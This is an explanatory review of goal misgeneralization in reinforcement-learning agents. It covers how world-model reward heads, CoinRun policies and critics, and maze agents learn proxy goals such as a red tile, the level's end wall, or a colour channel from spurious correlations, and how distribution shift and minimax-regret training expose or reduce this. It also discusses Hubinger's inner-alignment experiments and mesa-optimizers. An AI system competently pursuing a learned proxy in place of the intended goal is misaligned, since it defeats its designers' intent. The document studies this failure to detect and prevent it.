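# How world-model agents learn proxy rewards from spurious correlations, and how distribution shift reveals them

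## The question, and the parts of a world-model agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to collect more reward over time. Some agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will respond to actions. Many world models have a separate output, the reward head, that predicts reward. Researchers usually have to infer an agent's learned goal from its behaviour. A reward head offers a more direct method, because anyone with access to the network can give it a situation and read the reward it predicts.

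Suppose an agent walks through mazes, with an image of the maze as its input. It earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a coin, and the episode then ends. In every training maze, the coin lies on the only red tile. After enough mazes, the reward head predicts 1 when the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise. It could have learned to detect the coin or the red tile, since either would produce the same predictions in training. We can find out which by testing it on new mazes, some with a coin on a grey tile and others with an empty red tile.

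The coin is the intended feature, the one the designer means to reward. The red tile is a proxy feature: it predicts reward in training only because it occurs with the coin. Correlated training is training in which the two always occur together. A separated test is a later trial that separates them, with the network's weights frozen. It matters that the episode ends when the agent picks up the coin. If play continued, the agent would be on a bare red tile earning nothing, and that experience alone could teach the reward head to distinguish the tile from the coin.

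One line of algebra captures the ambiguity. Let A be 1 when the agent reaches a coin and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 when it steps on a red tile and 0 otherwise. If A and B are equal at every step of training, then the estimate

predicted reward = wA + (1 − w)B

fits the data perfectly for every value of w, because the right-hand side reduces to A. More mazes of the same kind do not help, since the error is zero whatever w is. In a separated test, a coin on a grey tile gives a prediction of w and a bare red tile gives 1 − w. A neural network can also learn rules that are not weighted sums, so it takes both readings to identify what it has learned.

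| Rule in the reward head | Coin on red tile | Neither | Coin on grey tile | Bare red tile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin (w = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Red tile (w = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Equal mixture (w = ½) | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Coin and red tile together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Either one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training covers only the first two columns of predictions, where all five rules agree. Which rule a network learns depends on its inductive biases (the kinds of solution that its design and training procedure favour) and on chance, such as the random starting values of its weights. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that, in learning systems generally, two settings of the same network can do equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. The mazes are invented, but published games have the same structure. In the platform game CoinRun, "get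 the coin" and "go to the right" are equivalent reward functions when the coin always sits at the right-hand end of the level (*CoinRun*, 2023).

### DreamerV3, part by part

DreamerV3 is a convenient agent for this question because its parts are separate and labelled. It has a world model, an actor, or policy (the network that chooses actions), and a critic (the network that estimates total future reward from a given state). In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) applied DreamerV3, the third version of the algorithm, to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration, including collecting diamonds in the game *Minecraft*.

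At each time step, the world model first updates a memory vector, h, from its previous value, the previous action and the encoding of the previous image. An encoder then takes the new image and h and produces a compact code, z, made of discrete variables. Together, h and z form the latent state, the agent's summary of what it has observed so far. Three components take the latent state as input: a decoder that reconstructs the image, a reward head that predicts the current step's reward, and a continuation head that predicts whether the episode goes on. A separate network, the dynamics predictor, predicts z from h alone, so the model can simulate future steps without input from the environment.

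All of these parts learn together from stored experience. The training loss has three terms. The first penalizes errors in the three outputs, the second pulls the dynamics predictor's prediction towards the encoder's code, and the third, with a tenth of the weight, pulls the code towards that prediction.

The reward head outputs probabilities over a row of bins whose positions grow exponentially in both directions from zero. Its prediction is the average of those positions, weighted by the probabilities. During training, the reward the agent received is converted into a "two-hot" target, a vector with all its weight on the two bins nearest that reward and more on the nearer one. The loss is the cross-entropy between the head's probabilities and this target, which keeps the size of the updates independent of the size of the rewards. (One passage in Hafner and colleagues' article gives a squared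 error for the reward predictor, but the article's later description of the loss and its list of changes from earlier versions both give the two-hot form.) The output weights start at zero, so an untrained head always predicts zero reward, and any reliance on coins or tiles arises during training. Reliance on a feature means how much the prediction changes when that feature changes and the other stays fixed. The loss doesn't measure reliance because it only compares predicted rewards with received ones, and the coin rule and the tile rule score the same in the correlated mazes.

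DreamerV3's latent state probably contains both features. Hafner and colleagues tested which training signals the latent state needs by blocking either those from reward and value prediction or those from image reconstruction, and found that performance depends mainly on reconstruction. Training the decoder to reconstruct the maze encourages the latent state to keep both the coin and the colour of the floor, whichever the reward head uses. The reward head has only one layer, so it largely selects among features already in the latent state.

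The actor and critic learn from imagined rollouts, which are sequences that the world model generates by itself. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, keeps the word "trajectory" for real experience and "rollout" for the imagined kind, a useful habit. A rollout in DreamerV3 begins from the latent state of some stored moment. The actor chooses an action, the memory vector updates, the dynamics predictor supplies the next code, and the reward and continuation heads supply their predictions for the new state. The process repeats up to a horizon of 16 steps. The return at each step, meaning the total reward from there on with later rewards discounted, then follows from a recursive formula:

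R(t) = r(t) + γ c(t) [(1 − λ) v(t) + λ R(t+1)]

Here r is the predicted reward, c the continuation flag and v the critic's estimate. The discount factor γ is 0.997, and λ sets the balance between the critic's estimate and the rewards further along the rollout. The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor learns to make an action more likely when its return exceeds the critic's estimate, and it gets a small bonus for varying its choices. The critic also trains on real stored rewards, with less weight, but the actor learns only from imagined rollouts, so the reward head predicts every reward that directly shapes the actor's behaviour.

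When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, however, it samples an action from the actor without looking ahead or using the reward head. Seeing the agent walk to a bare red tile is therefore direct evidence about the actor, but only indirect evidence about the reward head. Imagined rollouts start from training mazes, so if the dynamics predictor is accurate, the imagined coins lie on red tiles too. The actor's training then leaves the same ambiguity between coin and tile, and the actor could resolve it differently from the reward head that trained it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a split of this kind in a CoinRun agent without a world model, whose actor and critic had learned different proxies.

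### Agents that search when they act

Other agents use their reward predictions when choosing an action. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, whose model has three functions. The first turns past observations into a starting latent state. The second takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state. The third estimates, for any latent state, which actions look promising and how much reward will follow.

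Before each move, MuZero uses these predictions to build a tree of possible futures. Each simulation descends the tree, choosing at each branch the action with the best combination of estimated value and a bonus for rarely tried actions. At the edge of the tree, it adds one new state. It then sums the discounted predicted rewards along the path and the discounted estimated value of the final state, and uses the total to update the value estimates of the actions it took. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then selects its move according to how often the search visited each option. If the reward head predicts 1 for a bare red tile, the search visits branches leading there more often, and the agent turns towards the tile without further training.

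Even in MuZero, behaviour is an imperfect readout of the reward head. When a coin is many steps away, few simulations will reach the rewarded step, so the search has to rely on the value estimate. Schrittwieser and colleagues also found that MuZero performed well in Atari with a single simulation per move, which amounts to acting from the policy network alone. Unlike DreamerV3, MuZero has no decoder, so its latent state needs to hold only what helps to predict rewards, values and actions. In the correlated mazes, the red tile would be enough for that, so the latent state could omit the coin altogether. If it did, the reward head could not respond to a coin on a grey tile, and retraining the head alone would not fix this.

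### The wrong goal and the loss of skill

An agent can do badly in a new maze because it blunders into walls, or because it walks efficiently past the coin to an empty red tile. The second kind of failure is goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define it for an agent trained on one reward function and then moved to a changed environment, where it earns little reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward function. Their formal definition compares how probable the agent's path is under a mixture of goal-directed policies with how probable it is under a mixture of arbitrary ones. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization if reward is low and the path is more probable under the goal-directed mixture.

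Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must still have the capabilities that the intended goal would require in the new setting. Their provisional test is whether a little extra tuning would make the agent succeed. One of their example agents shows both kinds of failure. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it lost the ability to navigate and got stuck in one place. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around the obstacles and kept collecting negative rewards, although it could observe those rewards as it received them.

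Both definitions concern behaviour, and the one from Shah and colleagues explicitly does not require the network to represent a goal internally. A reward head is an internal part, so what it has learned may not match what the agent does. For example, a DreamerV3 agent could walk to the red tile although its reward head had learned "coin", or walk to the coin although the head had learned "red tile". A full account of the maze agent therefore has to cover what the reward head has learned as well as where the agent goes.

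Langosco and colleagues remark that capabilities correspond roughly to an understanding of the environment's dynamics, and goals to an understanding of its reward function. A world-model agent predicts dynamics and reward separately, so either prediction can get better or worse without the other changing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) argues that if an agent plans with a learned transition model and scores its plans with a learned reward model, a better transition model will probably reduce failures of competence. But if the reward model has a systematic bias, the same improvement can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. In the maze, a planner with the tile rule and a poor transition model wanders and sometimes hits the coin by accident. With an accurate transition model,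 it reaches the red tile every time.

This argument rests on the structure of such an agent, and Ngo and colleagues report no experiment on it. It applies most clearly to planners like PlaNet, an earlier agent they describe. PlaNet generates many action sequences, predicts where each would lead and ranks them by total predicted reward. The effect is less certain for DreamerV3, because a better dynamics predictor gives the actor more accurate practice, but only in mazes where the coin and the tile still coincide.

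Perfect correlation is the extreme case, and Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, also allow for exceptions in training. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal, and distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the true goal by more than a set amount, C. In a "proxy-distinguishing distribution shift", the fraction of distinguishing levels rises from a small α in training to a larger β in deployment. They prove that if α is no greater than the margin by which training may fall short of the best possible score, then some policy within that margin pursues the proxy everywhere and, in deployment, falls short on the true goal by more than β times C. Adding a few mazes with the coin on a grey tile may therefore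 not prevent the agent from learning the proxy, though the theorem shows only that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Their proposed remedy, an adversary that keeps choosing the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the optimum, needs distinguishing levels to train on, and the coin-and-tile game has none.

### Hubinger's proposal and the state of the evidence

The idea of training an agent where several objectives fit the reward, then testing it where they differ, goes back at least to Hubinger (2019). *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* lists several experiments on whether a trained network's own objective matches the one it was trained on. Under the heading "objective unidentifiability", Hubinger suggested training an agent in an environment where several simple, obvious objectives would explain the reward equally well, then testing it in environments that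 distinguish them. He was most interested in cases where the agent competently pursues a proxy but scores badly on the true reward. He also suggested varying the network's capacity and inductive biases to see whether the preferred proxy changes.

He also cautioned that the experiment might need "some sort of optimization-as-a-layer", a part of the network built to solve an optimization problem. An ordinary network might simply fail in unfamiliar mazes, leaving no competent behaviour from which to infer a goal. A commenter suggested SATNet, a solver for logical constraints that can sit inside a neural network. His concern belongs to a wider theory of mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves search for actions or plans that score well on an internal objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) attributes the difficulty to training, which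 selects such a network by its output and never directly by its internal objective. MuZero partly addresses the caution, since its designers built search into the agent and made the predicted reward a separate output.

Another item on Hubinger's list, "robust reward learning", is even closer to the maze question. He proposed training a model-based agent that predicts reward and comparing the objective it learns with the actual reward. The agent would then be trained again on inputs chosen to make the reward estimates differ as much as possible, and the comparison repeated. Together, the two proposals amount to the coin-and-tile experiment on a reward head. Hubinger described the post as mostly a "brain dump" that would need much more work. Four years later, the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) repeated his proposals and still found few empirical studies of the problem.

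Nobody appears to have published the combined experiment since. Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to December 2026 found no study that trains a world-model agent on two features that always coincide, then separates them and measures which one the reward head uses. The searches could have missed work that appeared only on a forum or a company's website. Existing studies cover parts of the design. Langosco and colleagues and Abdel Sadek and colleagues separated the features, but in agents without a reward head. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) and *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) examine learned reward functions that depend on the wrong feature. Those functions are learned from people's or simulated judges' preferences between behaviours and are not part of the agent.

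Research on world models under changed conditions has mostly had other aims. *Seeing is not Believing* (2023) trains a model to predict the next state and the reward when features of the state are spuriously correlated. To make the agent robust, it adds a penalty that pushes the model to drop unnecessary inputs, which discourages the reliance that the maze experiment would measure. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) exposes DreamerV3 to glare, blocked views and other sensor faults, and records its reward and how far each observation departs from the model's prediction. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests whether world models still predict dynamics well when familiar states and actions occur in new combinations because the goal behind the behaviour has changed. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* reports that the reward model of Dreamer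 4, the successor to DreamerV3, accurately identifies task success even in imagined scenarios, but every rule in the table above would also be accurate when the usual cues occur together.

The closest study is Nijjer's *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026), which trained DreamerV3 agents on a series of small grid mazes and read the reward head directly. To test whether the head forgets, Nijjer compared its average prediction at steps where the agent succeeded with its average at steps that earned nothing, and tracked the gap as the agent moved on to new tasks. He did not deliberately make two features coincide, so a head that had learned the equivalent of "red tile" could have passed his test as easily as one that had learned "coin".

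## CoinRun: a policy and a value estimate that learned different proxies

The first experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization used agents with neither a world model nor a reward head. Langosco and colleagues trained them to play CoinRun, in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ended the episode. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. To separate the coin from the end of the level, the researchers then tested the agents with the coin at a random reachable spot. The agents still dodged the hazards, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same.

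An agent that crosses a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a baseline. In the replication in *CoinRun*, the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, while a baseline program that switched at random between three rightward moves collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the trained agent did better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

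Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network that has memory, averaging over ten seeds. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's reward barely changed, which suggests that it had been finding coins by chance. In Langosco and colleagues' results, however, the agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so they may have been weakly attracted to it.

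### The critic and the end wall

Langosco and colleagues trained their agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains an actor and a critic together. Both were small networks on top of a shared image-processing network. As in DreamerV3, the actor learns from the critic's estimate but doesn't use it to pick actions.

To find out what the critic had learned, the experimenters compared its average output on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, some with a coin visible and some without. A critic that had linked reward to coins should give a higher estimate when a coin is in view, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else. The experimenters also mapped how strongly each pixel influenced the estimate, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They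 treat these maps as weaker evidence, because the coin might still matter somewhat and the direction of a pixel's influence is often hard to interpret.

A critic estimates the reward that this particular actor will go on to earn, so if the actor is about to run past a coin in the middle of a level, an estimate that ignores the coin isn't badly wrong. The error is clearest at the end of a level when there is no coin there, because the estimate is high even though the agent will probably earn nothing more.

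The end wall was solid in training, so "move right" and "go to the end wall" both described what the agent did. To distinguish them, the experimenters built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. If the actor shared the critic's proxy, it would stop at the wall or come back after passing it. Instead, it went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall. The actor was therefore following what Langosco and colleagues call "a non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy": it had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to favour the wall.

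This mismatch is a problem for any attempt to infer an agent's goal from one of its components. Someone who inspected only the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall, and would have been wrong all 114 times. Watching only the agent's behavior would have given no reason to suspect that the wall affected the critic's value estimates. Langosco and colleagues add that such a mismatch could produce goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function. Finding the right goal in one component therefore doesn't establish that the agent will behave well.

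It is less clear why the two diverged. One possible explanation is that the actor and critic need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared agents whose actor and critic share an image-processing network with agents in which each has its own, and found that separate networks extracted different information. In PPO agents trained on Procgen, the suite of games that includes CoinRun, separation increased the information about which action the agent had just taken by 23% in the actor's network and reduced it by 48% in the critic's. Information that links one moment to the next fell by 96% in the actor's network and rose by 324% in the critic's. An actor that mostly represents which action to take might well learn to move right, while a critic that represents progress through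 the level might learn to value a landmark. But Langosco and colleagues' agents had a shared network, so this specialization can be only part of the explanation, if it applies at all.

This case applies to reward heads only by analogy. A critic predicts future return, which depends on what earns reward, how the actor behaves and how the level usually unfolds. A high estimate beside the wall could mean that the critic treats the wall itself as the source of reward, or that it predicts a coin there because there always was one. A reward head predicts the reward of a single step, so when the agent touches a misplaced coin, the head doesn't need to forecast later rewards. It could therefore be right even in an agent whose critic responds only to the wall. Still, the policy and the value estimate learned different proxies from the same experience and image features, and a reward head trained alongside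 them could also learn its own.

### How many exceptions it takes

In these experiments the proxy matched the reward perfectly during training. Weakening that match slightly was sometimes enough to keep agents from learning the proxy. Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some fraction of the levels. At 2% (about 2,000 of 100,000 levels), agents pursued the coin far more reliably, and higher fractions helped further. Shah and colleagues instead placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each level, in steps of a tenth of the level's length, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

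The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game where the agent is a mouse and the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, probably because going to the corner still works fairly well when the cheese is only a few squares away. Training examples where the proxy fails seem to help most when following it loses the agent a lot of reward.

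Langosco and colleagues did not test any fraction of exceptions between zero and 2%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested that range in three small grid mazes of their own, with fractions from 1 level in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Their theorem calls these exceptions distinguishing levels. Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but not if walls seal the cheese off, because then every policy scores zero and the agent learns nothing from the level.

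In the first environment, the mouse's goal is cheese that usually lies in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. The third rewards the mouse for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so collecting them all mostly wastes time.

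Under ordinary training, which samples levels at random from a fixed mixture, agents pursued the proxy unless distinguishing levels made up at least about 10% of training in the corner and chest environments, or about 1% in the dish environment. These agents did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones, so they had kept their skills. The thresholds, like the 2% from CoinRun, are specific to their games and training budgets. In the dish environment, for example, agents trained with one distinguishing level in a thousand gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued beyond 200 million steps. At lower fractions, even 1.5 billion steps gave diminishing returns.

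The form of the input also mattered. Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave the network six copies of the dish's position and one of the cheese's, to bias learning towards the proxy. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of the dish's position made training much more likely to fail.

### Training on the levels with most regret

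The adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose as a remedy chooses levels by regret, the gap between the best possible result in a level and the result the agent gets:

regret(π, θ) = V*(θ) − V(π, θ)

Here π is the policy, θ the level, V(π, θ) the policy's expected return on the true goal, and V*(θ) the highest expected return any policy could achieve on that level. Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so a failure in one level out of a thousand has little effect. In minimax-regret training, the adversary looks for the mix of levels with the highest regret, and the agent tries to minimize that regret. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary can keep choosing mazes where the cheese is far from the corner.

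Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in the ideal case. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on any mix of levels, including the one it meets in deployment. If the agent sees only part of the level, there may be no policy that is optimal in every level, and the guarantee weakens.

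The adversary should seek high regret, not merely low reward. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried an adversary that minimized reward in the corner environment, it filled about 80% of its stock with unsolvable mazes in most runs, and the agents failed even on ordinary levels. An unsolvable maze gives low reward but no regret, because no agent could have done better.

Real adversaries have to find these levels and estimate the regret. The simpler one in the experiments stores 4,096 levels sampled from the training mixture and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other, ACCEL, also makes altered copies of levels, for instance by moving walls or the mouse's starting position. In the main experiments, its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Each adversary estimated regret in two ways. One compares the agent's current return with the highest return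 it has achieved in that level, and the other uses the exact optimum, which the experimenters computed by searching the maze.

In the corner environment, all of these combinations prevented goal misgeneralization when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while ordinary training did not. The strongest combination, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every nonzero fraction tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

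However, the exact optimum is rarely available outside small mazes, and in the chest environment, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. High returns are hard to reach by chance when chests are scarce, so the highest return seen so far was a poor guide to what was possible, and the adversary concentrated on the wrong levels. The weaker methods also failed when distinguishing levels were very rare. Even some agents with good average scores handled particular cheese positions badly.

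When the training mixture contained no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Using ACCEL this way requires a means of separating the features and a reward that is reliable once they are separate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the second assumption explicitly. They also mention world models as a possible place to train on unusual levels, but the assumption is a serious obstacle there because the reward comes from the reward head. If that head has learned the proxy, an agent that follows the proxy will show no regret, and the adversary will have nothing to exploit.

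### Telling a wrong goal from lost skill

To distinguish a wrong goal from lost skill, Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization compares two explanations of an agent's path, a method they took from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. The idea goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by treating it as pursuing a goal. Orseau and colleagues turned the choice into a calculation. A "device" is a rule that maps inputs to actions, and an "agent" is something that acts to maximize a reward function. With equal prior odds for the two kinds of explanation, Bayes' rule gives

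P(agent | path) = p_agent / (p_agent + p_device)

where p_agent is the average probability of the observed path over many possible goals, and p_device is its average probability over many possible rules.

Langosco and colleagues tried this on a 20-by-20 grid. The possible goals were to reach a particular accessible square or to reach the current target wherever it was. Each agent usually takes a best action for its goal, but takes another action at some error rate. The calculation averages over all error rates, so occasional errors have little effect on the result. A device chooses its move based on the type of square directly ahead of it.

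They generated the paths by rule, rather than taking them from trained networks, to imitate four kinds of policy. An ordinary path goes straight to a fixed target. A misgeneralizing path goes straight to the target's old position after the target has moved, as the maze agents did. A path with lost skill wanders at random for 50 steps, unless it reaches a memorized route, which it then follows. A robust path goes straight to the target wherever it is. In the table, lower numbers in the middle columns mean the explanation makes the path more probable.

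| Path | −log probability, agents | −log probability, devices | P(agent given path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralizing | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Lost skill | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The calculation separates lost skill from the other three. It correctly gives the misgeneralizing and robust paths the same probability, because both head efficiently for a target. The definition's other condition, that reward is low, distinguishes those two. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues define goal-directedness formally but never define low reward. This matters in practice because, without a baseline, an agent that collects 59% of the coins by accident looks moderately successful.

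Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. They also find the division into agents and devices somewhat restrictive, since a system of several agents doesn't fit it naturally. The answer also depends on the observer's priors, which Orseau and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a subjective probability. In their example, a thermostat is about equally simple to describe as a rule about temperature or as something that aims at a temperature. "Move right" may be a similar case, since the program that only moved right is plainly a device but collected almost as many coins as the trained agent. Langosco and colleagues did not apply the calculation to their CoinRun networks, so the evidence that those networks kept their skills is that they still got through the levels.

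Later work has tried to extend such measures. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tested theirs only in small gridworlds, and attempts experiments in more complex environments. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure that also covers cases where the system's goal is unknown, as it is when someone first sees an agent run past a coin.

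## Maze agents forced to choose between colour and shape

In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the proxies were directions or places. Langosco and colleagues also tested an agent that could learn to pursue either the colour or the shape of a single object. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each maze, so location could not serve as a proxy. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. Its training was equally consistent with seeking lines and seeking yellow objects, so this is goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted lines.

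### Colour channels and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek found in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that the test was uneven because the agent could see the gem more often than the line. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels, but the agent receives a copy shrunk to 64 by 64. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about a fifth of the time. Objects that survived were one to four pixels in size. The agent therefore often picked the gem when it could not see the line.

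Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version in which every maze is 5 by 5 squares and has no dead ends, so the agent can always reach one object without crossing the other. They redrew the objects in pure colours, with shapes that were visible at the agent's resolution. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor, compared with 40 hours for the original, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. Most conditions had 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training mazes. Each agent played the same 1,000 test levels.

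The researchers measured skill by average episode length, which was 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. To estimate how often agents touch an object by accident, they paired the yellow line with an invisible object. Agents stepped on the invisible object about 20% of the time, so the researchers treated an 80% choice rate as a full preference.

When choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents kept their skills and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original test. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others trained the same way still preferred the gem. This result is odd if the agents had simply learned to seek yellow objects or lines, because neither rule distinguishes a red line from a green one.

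Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how images are encoded. The network receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow combines full red and full green. An agent can therefore find the yellow line using either the red grid or the green grid, and both work perfectly in training. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks just like the training goal, and a red line on a black background is invisible.

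Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this with agents trained and tested on black backgrounds. Agents that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, and this relationship accounted for 56% of the variation between agents. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice of channel, which changed with the seed. However, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape. Another 100 agents trained on a pure red line, which appears in only one channel, so they should have had no choice of channel. They still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers could not explain why.

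Of another 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### Preference scores for 108 agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more combinations of colour and shape. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes towards a goal object that was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other step gave a reward of −0.1. They trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals for 3 million steps. Then they made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108 agents.

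For the tests, Brown and Young added a new colour, green, and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. They recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps.

They summarized these choices with Elo scores, a system best known for ranking chess players. Each object gets one score, V, for each agent, and the difference between two scores gives the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B:

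P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

Suppose an agent's scores are 300 for a red cross, 100 for a red ring and −100 for a blue ring. A 200-point gap means the agent should choose the red cross over the red ring 76% of the time, and the red ring over the blue ring equally often. The gap between the red cross and the blue ring is 400 points, so the agent should choose the cross 91% of the time. If it instead chose evenly between those two, no set of scores could fit all three results. Reaching neither object has a score of zero, so the blue ring's score of −100 means the agent reaches it in only 36% of the episodes that don't end at the other object.

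To find out whether real choices were this consistent, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some that trained with an extra, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents were this consistent even though nothing in training required them to rank unfamiliar objects. However, like the agents in the two earlier studies, they were all model-free (they had no world model), so the scores describe their behaviour and not the predictions of a reward head.

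Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature shows how strongly an agent pursues that feature. Shape usually guided choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But whether an agent preferred shape or colour depended on the particular shape and colour. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, whereas the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Agents typically ignored most test objects, although they pursued more of them after training on goals with more distinct features.

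### How an earlier goal affects a later one

The two-stage agents kept preferences from their first goal after training on a second. One agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross. After the second stage, it strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds as well as crosses, even though neither blue nor diamonds had brought any reward for 3 million steps. Across the two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that never trained on them.

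When the two goals shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger and its preference for the new feature developed poorly. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross ended with a stronger preference for red and a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The training curves suggest that this happened because an agent that heads for anything red can collect the reward for red crosses without learning about crosses. Performance usually dropped when the goal changed, but in some cases it did not, because the agent was already pursuing a feature of the new goal.

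As a result, training order mattered when the goals shared a feature. Agents were often much less drawn to crosses if the cross came in the second stage than in the first. Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals shared no features.

### Why colour won in one maze and shape in another

Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, the usual design for processing images. The evidence for a general bias is mixed. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which Brown and Young cite, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues tested whether image classifiers matched a pictured object to one of the same shape or one of the same colour. Across 15 networks, the share of shape matches rose from 0.448 at the start of training to 0.628 at the end. Ritter and colleagues attribute the bias partly to the architecture and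 partly to the training data, a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet. Brown and Young's agents started from random weights and saw only mazes, so they could not have picked up the bias from photographs.

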